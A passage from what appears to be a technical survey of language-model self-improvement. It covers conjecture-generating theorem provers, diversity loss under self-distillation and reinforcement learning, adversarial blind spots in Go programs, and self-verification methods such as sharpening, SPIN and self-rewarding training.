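Larger runs confirmed the prediction. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU days for expert iteration on Lean-workbook, a large collection of problems translated into Lean, and proved 13.2% of the statements. Dong and Ma (2025) point out in *STP* that 98.5% of the computation used to sample proofs in that run produced none. In their own experiment with Isabelle, another proof language, a model that had proved 11.4% of the statements made 2.5 million attempts at the rest. Only 131 succeeded, or about one in 19,000. Training on so few proofs had almost no effect.

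### Inventing problems at the edge of ability

Dong and Ma's system, STP, trains one model both to prove theorems and to propose new ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads a theorem it has proved, along with a lemma from the proof, and writes a related conjecture.
2. It makes 32 attempts to prove each selected conjecture and each unproved statement in the dataset.
3. It trains on correct proofs of statements that it proves less than half the time.
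4. It trains to write conjectures like those it proved in at most a quarter of its attempts, but at least once.

For example, given 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the model produced the harder statement 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ. Filters remove conjectures that are long but have short proofs, and a weighting step keeps the conjectures close in topic to the unproved statements.

In the Isabelle experiment, the model proved at least 47% of its conjectures, so it had far more to learn from. In Lean, after 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the dataset, more than twice the earlier 13.2%. Some of that difference comes from a stronger starting model, which had already trained on the same dataset. But when Dong and Ma continued ordinary expert iteration from the same starting model, the model improved much more slowly than it did with STP.

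The 28.5% score leaves less room for improvement than it suggests. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and judged only seven provable. Most of the others had lost an assumption when they were translated into Lean. From this sample, the best possible score is estimated at about 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.7% to 68.5%. The skill also carried over to other problems. A version trained only on Lean-workbook solved 61.1% of miniF2F, a high-school-level test, with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for the same starting model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

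STP can stall in its own ways. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in a longer run of 200 rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 Lean problems. In its version of expert iteration, the number of newly solved problems per round fell towards zero.

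Their method, SGS, gives the conjecture-writing model one unsolved problem at a time and prompts it to write an easier, related one. A frozen copy of the starting model, the *guide*, scores each conjecture for relevance and simplicity. In fewer than 80 rounds, SGS passed the level at which their best loop without new problems was projected to level off. Curves fitted to the results suggest that SGS would level off at 67.1% of the problems, 7% higher than the other loop. SGS also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the other loop never solved, but it made twice as many attempts, and a second run of the other loop might have solved some of them too.

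Bailey and colleagues removed parts of SGS to see which ones mattered:

- **No target problem.** The model still wrote many conjectures of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help it solve any more of the original problems.
- **No guide.** The fitted ceiling fell to 65.5%. Over 80% of the conjectures eventually had the form "A or B or C", which made them artificially complicated. The 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fit.
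- **No training for the conjecture writer.** The prover soon mastered the kinds of problem this fixed model could write. Results were better than with no new problems but worse than in the version without a guide.

A fixed source of new problems therefore raises the plateau, and one that improves with the prover also delays it, but neither removes it, at least according to the fitted curves. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) offers a way to think about this limit by linking two theorems when every prover of a given type has similar success rates on both. A conjecture is then a useful stepping stone if it links a theorem the prover can already prove to one it can't. Bailey and colleagues expect that the guide will also have to learn, because the most useful stepping stones change as the prover improves.

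Generating useful new problems also requires a prover that still varies its attempts. When Bailey and colleagues replaced SGS's training method for the prover with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the prover's output quickly became almost deterministic. It then solved most problems either every time or never, so the conjecture writer earned almost no reward and stopped learning. The final solve rate was essentially the same as without invented problems.

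## Does the learner lose variety?

A model can become more accurate on average yet solve fewer problems when given many attempts at each. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 20% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 20%, and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. After training, it solves seven of the problems every time and the other three never. Its pass@1 has risen to 70%, but its pass@16 has fallen to 70%, because extra attempts only repeat the same successes and failures. Anyone who can check six or more answers per problem can expect to solve more problems with the original model.

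### Why demonstrations favour the common answer

In the ten-attempt example, filtering raised factoring from 15% to 75% and substitution from 5% to 25%, so factoring stayed three times as likely as substitution. Self-distillation can change that ratio. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies the version of SDPO in which the hint is another correct attempt. If factoring is the more common method, most hints will use it. A teacher given such a hint will tend to favour factoring, even when the student's substitution is equally correct.

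Their proof takes the teacher to be the starting policy π₀ with a correct demonstration d in its input. The student minimises its average reverse KL from this teacher, plus β times its reverse KL from π₀. The best policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(average of i(y, d) / (1 + β)), where i(y, d) = log [π₀(y given d) / π₀(y)].

The average is over the demonstrations. The quantity i(y, d), the *pointwise conditional mutual information*, measures how much reading demonstration d raises the log-probability of answer y. Reward affects this formula only by deciding which attempts can serve as demonstrations.

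If the starting policy makes one correct answer k times as likely as another, the new ratio is

k · exp(gap / (1 + β)),

where the gap is the difference between the two answers' average i. Take k = 3 and a gap of 1 *nat*, the unit of natural logarithms. With no penalty, the ratio becomes 3 × e, or about 8.2. With β = 1 it becomes 3 × e^0.5, or about 4.9. Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of two correct answers by the same factor, because they have the same reward, so their ratio stays at 3.

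This does no harm on a problem that both methods solve. But suppose the same ratio carries over to a new problem that only substitution solves. At a ratio of 3, a quarter of attempts use substitution, so 16 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one that uses it. At a ratio of 8.2, the chance is 84%. If five rounds each added 1 nat to the log of the ratio, the chance would be under 4%.

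The formula doesn't always favour the common answer. If the demonstrations supported the rarer answer more, the gap would be negative and the ratio would shrink. The proof also assumes a fixed teacher, while SDPO's teacher slowly follows the student.

### Experiments on lost variety

Nicolicioiu and colleagues first tested a moving teacher on a toy problem with 100 actions in four equal blocks. Actions in the first and third blocks earn a reward, and the starting policy has a peak in each block. The teacher is the student's own policy, with extra probability near one of the student's correct actions. GRPO kept probability on both rewarded blocks with any KL penalty above zero. Self-distillation collapsed, however large the KL penalty, to whichever rewarded block the starting policy slightly favoured.

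With a fixed teacher, a heavy enough penalty would have preserved the ratio. Here the favoured block supplies more of the demonstrations as the student changes, so the preference reinforces itself. But the experiment builds in the teacher's preference for nearby actions, so it can't show that language models have that preference.

The next test used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 16,000 graphs written as text. In each graph, four chains lead away from a start node. Each chain passes through words from one category, such as birds or fruits, and ends at a shape. The model has to find a path to a named shape, which appears at the end of two chains. Some correct paths have 11 nodes and others have 15, so a model could do well by learning only the short ones.

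Self-distillation had good pass@1 on similar graphs, and the best pass@1 of any method on graphs with 20-node paths, but extra attempts added little. In a harder test, the researchers cut the chains leading to one of the two targets. Self-distillation solved none of these graphs, and its 64 attempts per graph covered the fewest categories. GRPO's attempts weren't very varied either until the researchers added a reward for using categories that the other attempts hadn't used.

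The students still settled on few categories when the researchers used more varied demonstrations as hints, taking correct paths from GRPO models trained for variety. One possible reason is that the formula averages logarithms, so a single demonstration that makes an answer very unlikely can outweigh several that mildly support it.

The third test used science questions in four subjects, with three runs per method:

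| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo3-7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Allowing sixteen attempts instead of one raised Olmo3's score by 22.0 points after GRPO but only 6.4 after self-distillation. Using three demonstrations, each with its own teacher, did not restore the lost pass@16. The exception was materials science, where self-distilled Olmo3 scored higher than the GRPO version with both one attempt and sixteen.

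The science results are weaker evidence than the graph results because the science questions are multiple-choice. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, so a model can raise its pass@16 just by being inconsistent. The graph tasks largely avoid this problem because a random guess almost never produces a valid path.

The entropy of the model's next-token predictions, the usual warning sign, would have been misleading here. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models, reflecting more varied wording, but their answers were less varied and their pass@16 was lower.

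DistIL, the forward cross-entropy method, seems to lose less. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on the same four science subjects with Qwen3-8B, and its best-of-16 accuracy was generally higher than SDPO's. In biology, SDPO's fell sharply after about 100 steps. They also prove that lowering DistIL's loss raises a lower bound on

(teacher's success rate) × log(student's success rate).

On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, which favours problems the student rarely solves. But the best-of-16 comparison left out GRPO, so it doesn't show that DistIL keeps as much variety as ordinary reinforcement learning.

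### The case that training only concentrates existing abilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also flatten pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with an outside verifier. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

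Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess rarely passes every unit test. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones.

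*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model knew. They invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve it by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or in either direction at random. All three versions got about 80% of short problems right. When they were then trained with GRPO on longer problems, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%. The model that knew both strategies learned which one suited each type of problem and reached at least 95%. No new strategy appeared in any run. If this holds more widely,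 improvement depends on the variety of strategies a model already knows, and a round that discards a rarely used one may make later rounds less useful.

### The case for new abilities

One reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a short run mostly taught the model to format its answers, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. This is a real gain in reasoning, though it doesn't show that the model was previously unable to solve the newly solved problems.

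Another reply is that a new skill can be a combination of old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to predict what individual functions do to a string of letters. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another, in pairings it had not seen. The skill extended to longer chains of functions, and to a different task for which the model had learned only the basic steps. Next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

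Yuan and colleagues explain in a blog post about the experiments that practising the functions one at a time was not enough, and that the training problems had to require combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same asymmetry, and also that practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that training on a number game called Countdown carried over to larger problems and to solutions with unfamiliar structures.

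The clearest evidence comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small network from scratch on a symbol-rewriting game, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The hardest problems need more single steps than fit in the 256-token limit, so the model must combine steps to solve them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Its original training data contained no such shortcuts.

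The starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO with a reward only for the final result, it reliably solved them within 16 attempts each. Checking every rewrite showed that the model had built up a stock of valid shortcuts and reused them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also ran the filtered loop, which improved faster at first and then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid rewrite that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that too. GRPO also trains on failures, so it makes rewrites less likely if they appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. The main result held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model found, within 16 attempts, valid compressed solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

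Even so, sampling can't prove that an ability was absent. A policy that fails all 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@k over a whole test can fall even if training makes some problems newly solvable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most of GRPO's training effort goes to problems that can't raise pass@256. A problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so further training on it can only narrow the range of answers.

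In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it began failing all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

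The second experiment is better evidence because it changed the training. Updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. With no correct answers to reinforce, these updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. A method based on this idea kept the base model's pass@256 of 78.5% on an olympiad-level test, while plain REINFORCE lowered it to 68.7%. However, the method's pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

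Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a way to separate the useful changes from the loss of variety. They let a base model write its answers but replaced its next token whenever its top choice differed from that of its GRPO-trained version. This affected about 4% of tokens. The results on 120 competition problems were:

| Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
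|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with replacements | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The combination achieved nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved more problems than the GRPO model. It also solved more than the base model, but that difference could be due to chance.

The GRPO-trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same gave 35% of GRPO's improvement in pass@1. But rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy by more than half, so the trained model must have learned something about when to reconsider. Zhang and colleagues show that a trained model's own pass@256 can understate what it has learned, though they don't claim that the replaced tokens create solutions the base model could never have written.

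### What decides whether new solutions appear?

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no single answer because the result depends on how often the starting model already produces a complete solution and how well it carries out each step separately. If both are high, training makes existing solutions more frequent. If the model knows the steps but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, as long as the model produces some complete solutions during training. In tests on three small models, some versions that had mastered every step still learned nothing because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of training on examples that combine the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work.

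This fits the convergence proofs, in which a learner can't add actions that its starting policy never takes. Those proofs assume a separate entry for every situation, while a neural network shares its parameters between problems. Success on short chains of functions can therefore make a correct long chain more likely before the model has ever produced one. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but a model that goes from no successes in 1,024 attempts at a problem to a success within 16 has gained a new ability for any practical purpose.

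Outside help can also supply the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model teacher-written solutions to 20 problems at the limit of its ability, then ran GRPO, and repeated this for three rounds. Over five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The solutions added information from outside the loop, so this result is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning alone adds little.

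### Blind spots in Go programs

Self-play programs learn mostly from positions that their own games reach, so they can have serious weaknesses elsewhere. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and is far stronger than any human. Starting in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, though it was not a strong Go player in general.

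In the best-known attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then gradually encloses the ring, and KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to beat the programs with it without computer help. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

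The usual explanation is that endangered rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so its network gets little practice at judging them. Researchers tried adding hand-built examples of these positions to the training data, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with new versions of the ring trick. The programs had learned to handle the rings they practised on, but not to judge in general whether a ring is safe.

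## Can a learner improve by judging its own work?

When a model grades its own attempts, only the questions come from outside, so training can't teach it a fact it hadn't already at least partly learned. Grading can still help if the model is better at recognising good answers than at writing them.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process *sharpening*. The model scores its own answers, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. A single answer from the trained model can then be about as good as the best of 50 from the original model.

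Their theory uses a simple score, the log-probability that the model gives to the whole answer, so the best answer to a question is the one the model is most likely to write. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions.

A model writes one token at a time, so it can't look up its most likely answer, and picking the most likely token at each step can miss it. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40%. After A, it picks evenly among three continuations, so each full answer has a probability of 0.2. After B, it writes one continuation 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. Picking the most likely first token leads to A and misses this answer. Finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer takes one pass through the model.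 If an answer's probability exceeds one half, picking the most likely token at each step always finds it.

The fine-tuning version of sharpening samples N answers per question, keeps the most probable one and trains on it with cross-entropy. This works only if the model's most likely answer is among the N samples. The *coverage coefficient* C is 1 divided by that answer's probability, averaged over questions. If the probability is 1% on every question, C is 100. In that case, 100 samples miss the answer 37% of the time and 300 samples miss it 5% of the time.

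Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε². The fine-tuning version matches this limit. But C grows quickly with answer length. If every token of a 500-token answer has a probability of 0.99, C is about 150, and at 0.9 per token it exceeds 10²². Accepting any answer close enough to the most likely one requires much less coverage.

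The reinforcement learning version maximises the average score minus β times the KL from the starting model. Its exact solution raises each of the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 0.5 the power is 3, so an answer that was 1.2 times as likely as its rival becomes about 1.7 times as likely. This version can work with two answers per question, but it has trouble when two answers are almost equally likely, because their rewards are almost equal too. The fine-tuning version keeps the likelier answer whenever both turn up, however small the difference. But reinforcement learning can explore, and with a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers, the number of samples it needs no longer depends on C for some simple classes of model.

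Picking the most probable of 50 answers beat a single random sample for every model and task tested. It didn't always beat taking the most likely token at each step, and sometimes more samples made results worse, partly because short answers have higher probabilities and leave out the reasoning. Huang and colleagues then trained models on four promising pairings of model and task. At the best checkpoint, accuracy was 1.8% to 19.2% higher, in relative terms, than the original model's accuracy when taking the most likely token at each step.

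### The generation-verification gap

Sharpening makes a model better at a task only if its scores track correctness. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this directly. Their *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the model's answers after reweighting by its own scores, minus their accuracy before. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question and scores each from 0 to 1:

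| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Model's score | Probability × score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| C | No | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| D | Yes | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 62%, a gap of 22 points. Dividing this by the 60 points by which accuracy could have risen gives a *relative gap* of 0.37. Training on the new distribution would also halve the probability of D, a correct answer that the model underrates.

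If the model had scored A at 0.9, accuracy would have fallen to 37%. In general, the gap on a question equals the covariance between score and correctness, divided by the average score. The same kind of condition determines whether a small step toward a teacher raises reward.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of several families and compared different ways of asking a model to judge them. When the model reasoned first and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap on school mathematics grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, since stronger models leave less room for improvement. With nearly all methods, the smallest models had no positive gap, although they solved some of the problems. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the checking model and shrank with the size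 of the answering model, because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot.

The task matters as much as the model. These are results for the Qwen-2 family, in percentage points:

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

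A model that doesn't know who won a battle can't check the answer either, so self-checking offers models of any size almost no way to improve at trivia. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but even with small 4×4 puzzles, only the largest of the models tested could use the difference. Song and colleagues suspect that checking a grid still takes some planning, and that models have seen far less sudoku checking than mathematics checking.

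The gap shrinks as the loop repeats. For Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on school mathematics, at a similar rate for every size. When the models judged answers only by the probability they gave the word "Correct", with no reasoning, the gap nearly vanished after one round. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, which is what would happen if the models kept discarding answers like D.

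Part of the first round's improvement also came from something other than judgement. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more accuracy than the gap could explain, because they learned to put the answer in the format the test required. This gain would have looked like self-improvement in a simple comparison of scores before and after training.

### An equation for the levelling-off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this pattern into a pair of equations. The *solver* is the model's ordinary answer. The *verifier* is the answer it selects from several of its own, after discarding those it scores poorly. U_s and U_v are the average negative log-probabilities of the two, so lower values mean more confidence. Both fall at rates that depend on the difference between them:

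dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, where E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b.

The solver improves faster than the verifier (α > β), so the difference between U_s and U_v shrinks exponentially towards b/k. If b = 0, α = 4β, and U_s and U_v start at 100 and 80 (lower is better), both converge to 73.3. The solver ends up better than the original verifier because the verifier also improved a little. With a fixed verifier, the solver would have stopped at 80.

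Exponential curves fitted ten epochs of training for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with R² above 0.9. The model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, measured on the questions it had practised. The fit gives the equations less support than it seems to, because many processes that level off resemble an exponential over ten points. Sun and colleagues also chose the form of the equations to match observed behaviour rather than deriving it from how networks learn. The quantities in the equations measure the model's uncertainty, which would also fall if it were becoming sure of wrong answers.

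A more specific prediction is that a fixed amount of outside help has about the same effect whenever it arrives. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, in the first epoch, in the eighth, or evenly throughout training. Final accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points across the three schedules. On MATH, the help raised the two models' accuracy by 1.2 and 3.4 points. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference to one model and lowered the other's accuracy by 0.8 points. DeepSeek-V3 was only a few points more accurate on GSM8K than the models already were after training on their own answers.

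A learner can also get help from models no stronger than itself. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and treated the last answer as the group's. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics tests, and the generation-verification gap shrank by 26% to 40%, though the gains diminished with further epochs. It is unclear why the method works. The last model trains on the group's answer, but each of the others trains on its own answer, most strongly when that answer is least helpful for predicting the group's.

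### Consistency in place of judgement

A model can also improve without scoring anything. Models often answer a question differently when someone rephrases it, and at least one of those answers must be wrong. The method in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) replaces the model with the nearest *coherent* one, which gives the same distribution of answers to every equivalent wording.

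Suppose a model says yes to a question 90% of the time and to an equally common paraphrase 50% of the time. Measured by KL(new, old), the nearest coherent model takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds of 9 and 1 give 3, so it says yes 75% of the time to both. If the ideal model is itself coherent, then on average over the wordings

KL(ideal, new) ≤ KL(ideal, old) − KL(new, old).

The new model is therefore closer to the ideal by at least the size of the correction, whatever the ideal is. In the example, if the right answer is yes, the average log loss falls from 0.399 to 0.288. If the right answer is no, it falls by the same amount, from 1.498 to 1.386. But the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. In the second case, the chance of answering correctly drops from 30% to 25%. Log loss still improves because it heavily penalizes the old model for giving the right answer a probability of only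 10% on one wording.

If the two wordings should get different answers, the guarantee holds only when the ideal model's own inconsistency is small compared with the correction. The method also stalls after one round, because the model is then its own nearest coherent model and a second round with the same paraphrases changes nothing.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, extend the idea across different questions. They look for the set of answers that best predict one another, and show that debate between copies of a model is one way to search for it. They prove that when this search starts from a pre-trained model, it optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

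### SPIN and self-rewarding models

Two loops from January 2024 made the idea popular before most of this theory existed. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, SPIN. In each round, the model answers the prompts in an existing training set, then trains to raise the probability of the set's reference answers relative to its own. The updated model generates the answers to be rejected in the next round.

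SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers brought no gain or lowered scores. SPIN needs no judge because it assumes that the reference answer is always better than the model's own. The references supply outside information, but they also limit how much the model can improve. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the references. Training stops there by design, because the two can no longer be told apart.

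*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) removed that limit by letting the model grade its own answers. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt, was prompted to judge and score them, and was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. After three rounds it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. Its grading also improved, which would keep the verifier ahead of the solver for longer. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the method did poorly on mathematics, and addresses this by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

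*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of self-rewarding in which the reward is the current model's log-probability. A single round can fail when the starting model spreads its probability thinly, and the bound depends on the same coverage coefficient as in sharpening. Over many rounds, the starting model's influence fades exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

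"Failure" here means that the model gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less, so the theorem is about confidence. With the KL weight set to 1, each exact round squares every probability and rescales. If a wrong answer starts at 0.30 and the right one at 0.25, the wrong one is 1.2 times as likely at first and 18 times as likely after four rounds. By the theorem's definition the loop has then succeeded, even though the model's most likely answer is wrong. This example doesn't show how real models fare when they grade themselves for many rounds.

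### Training on unfiltered outputs

The most surprising recent result uses no scores, paraphrases or reference answers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and fine-tuned them on the results. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. Scores on LiveCodeBench v6 rose for all six models:

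| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

The improvement step is in the sampling settings. Plain samples couldn't have improved the model, because it already minimises the average cross-entropy on its own plain samples. *Temperature* T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *Truncation* discards unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the smallest set that covers 90% of the probability.

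Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a *lock*, only one token is right. If it has a probability of 90% and ten useless tokens have 1% each, truncation leaves only the right one. At a *fork*, several approaches would work. If three good options have 45%, 25% and 20%, and ten useless tokens share the rest, truncation keeps all three at 50%, 28% and 22%. Training on such samples reduces errors at locks while preserving the options at forks, which would explain why pass@5 rose as well. Even rare errors add up over a long program. With 500 locks and a 0.1% chance of an error at each, 39% of programs contain at least one.

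The gains from self-training don't seem to come mainly from correct solutions. In a stress test, Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training the model on these outputs still raised its pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%, provided that truncation was used when sampling from the trained model during evaluation.

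Zhang and colleagues tested whether better sampling settings could produce the same improvement without training. They varied the original model's temperature, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. They conclude that training changes the model in ways that no fixed setting can reproduce.

That can't be the whole explanation for the stress test. A student that fitted those samples perfectly would have learned the original model's probabilities at temperature 2, so sampling from it at temperature 0.9 would be the same as sampling from the original at 1.8 with the same truncation. Either the search over settings missed a good combination, or the student gained from fitting its data imperfectly, perhaps because it learned the general shape of the distribution before it learned the gibberish. Comparing students at different stages of training with the original model at the matching temperature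 could show which explanation is right.

Other experiments suggest that the gain depends on the model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that truncation helps only models whose accuracy collapses as temperature rises. For other models, it didn't improve results on school mathematics or general knowledge at ordinary temperatures.

Hao, Liang and colleagues point out in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) that the unfiltered method has not been tested for training skills other than programming. Their alternative uses a small labelled set, less than 5% of the training data, to find the directions in the model's internal activations that most affect correct answers. The model then writes its training text with its activations restricted to those directions. They report improvements of up to 16.3%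 over the starting models across programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but the labels bring back some outside information.

Correctness also matters more in some programming loops than the gibberish test implies. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), the filter runs each program and keeps those that pass. As the share of kept programs that were correct rose from 25% to 100%, the gain on new tasks rose roughly in proportion. A strict check on eight attempts per task beat a looser check on 32. Reshaping the token probabilities may produce a one-off improvement, but in that loop each round improved on the last only when an outside check selected the training examples.

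## What happens when self-judged training runs for many rounds?

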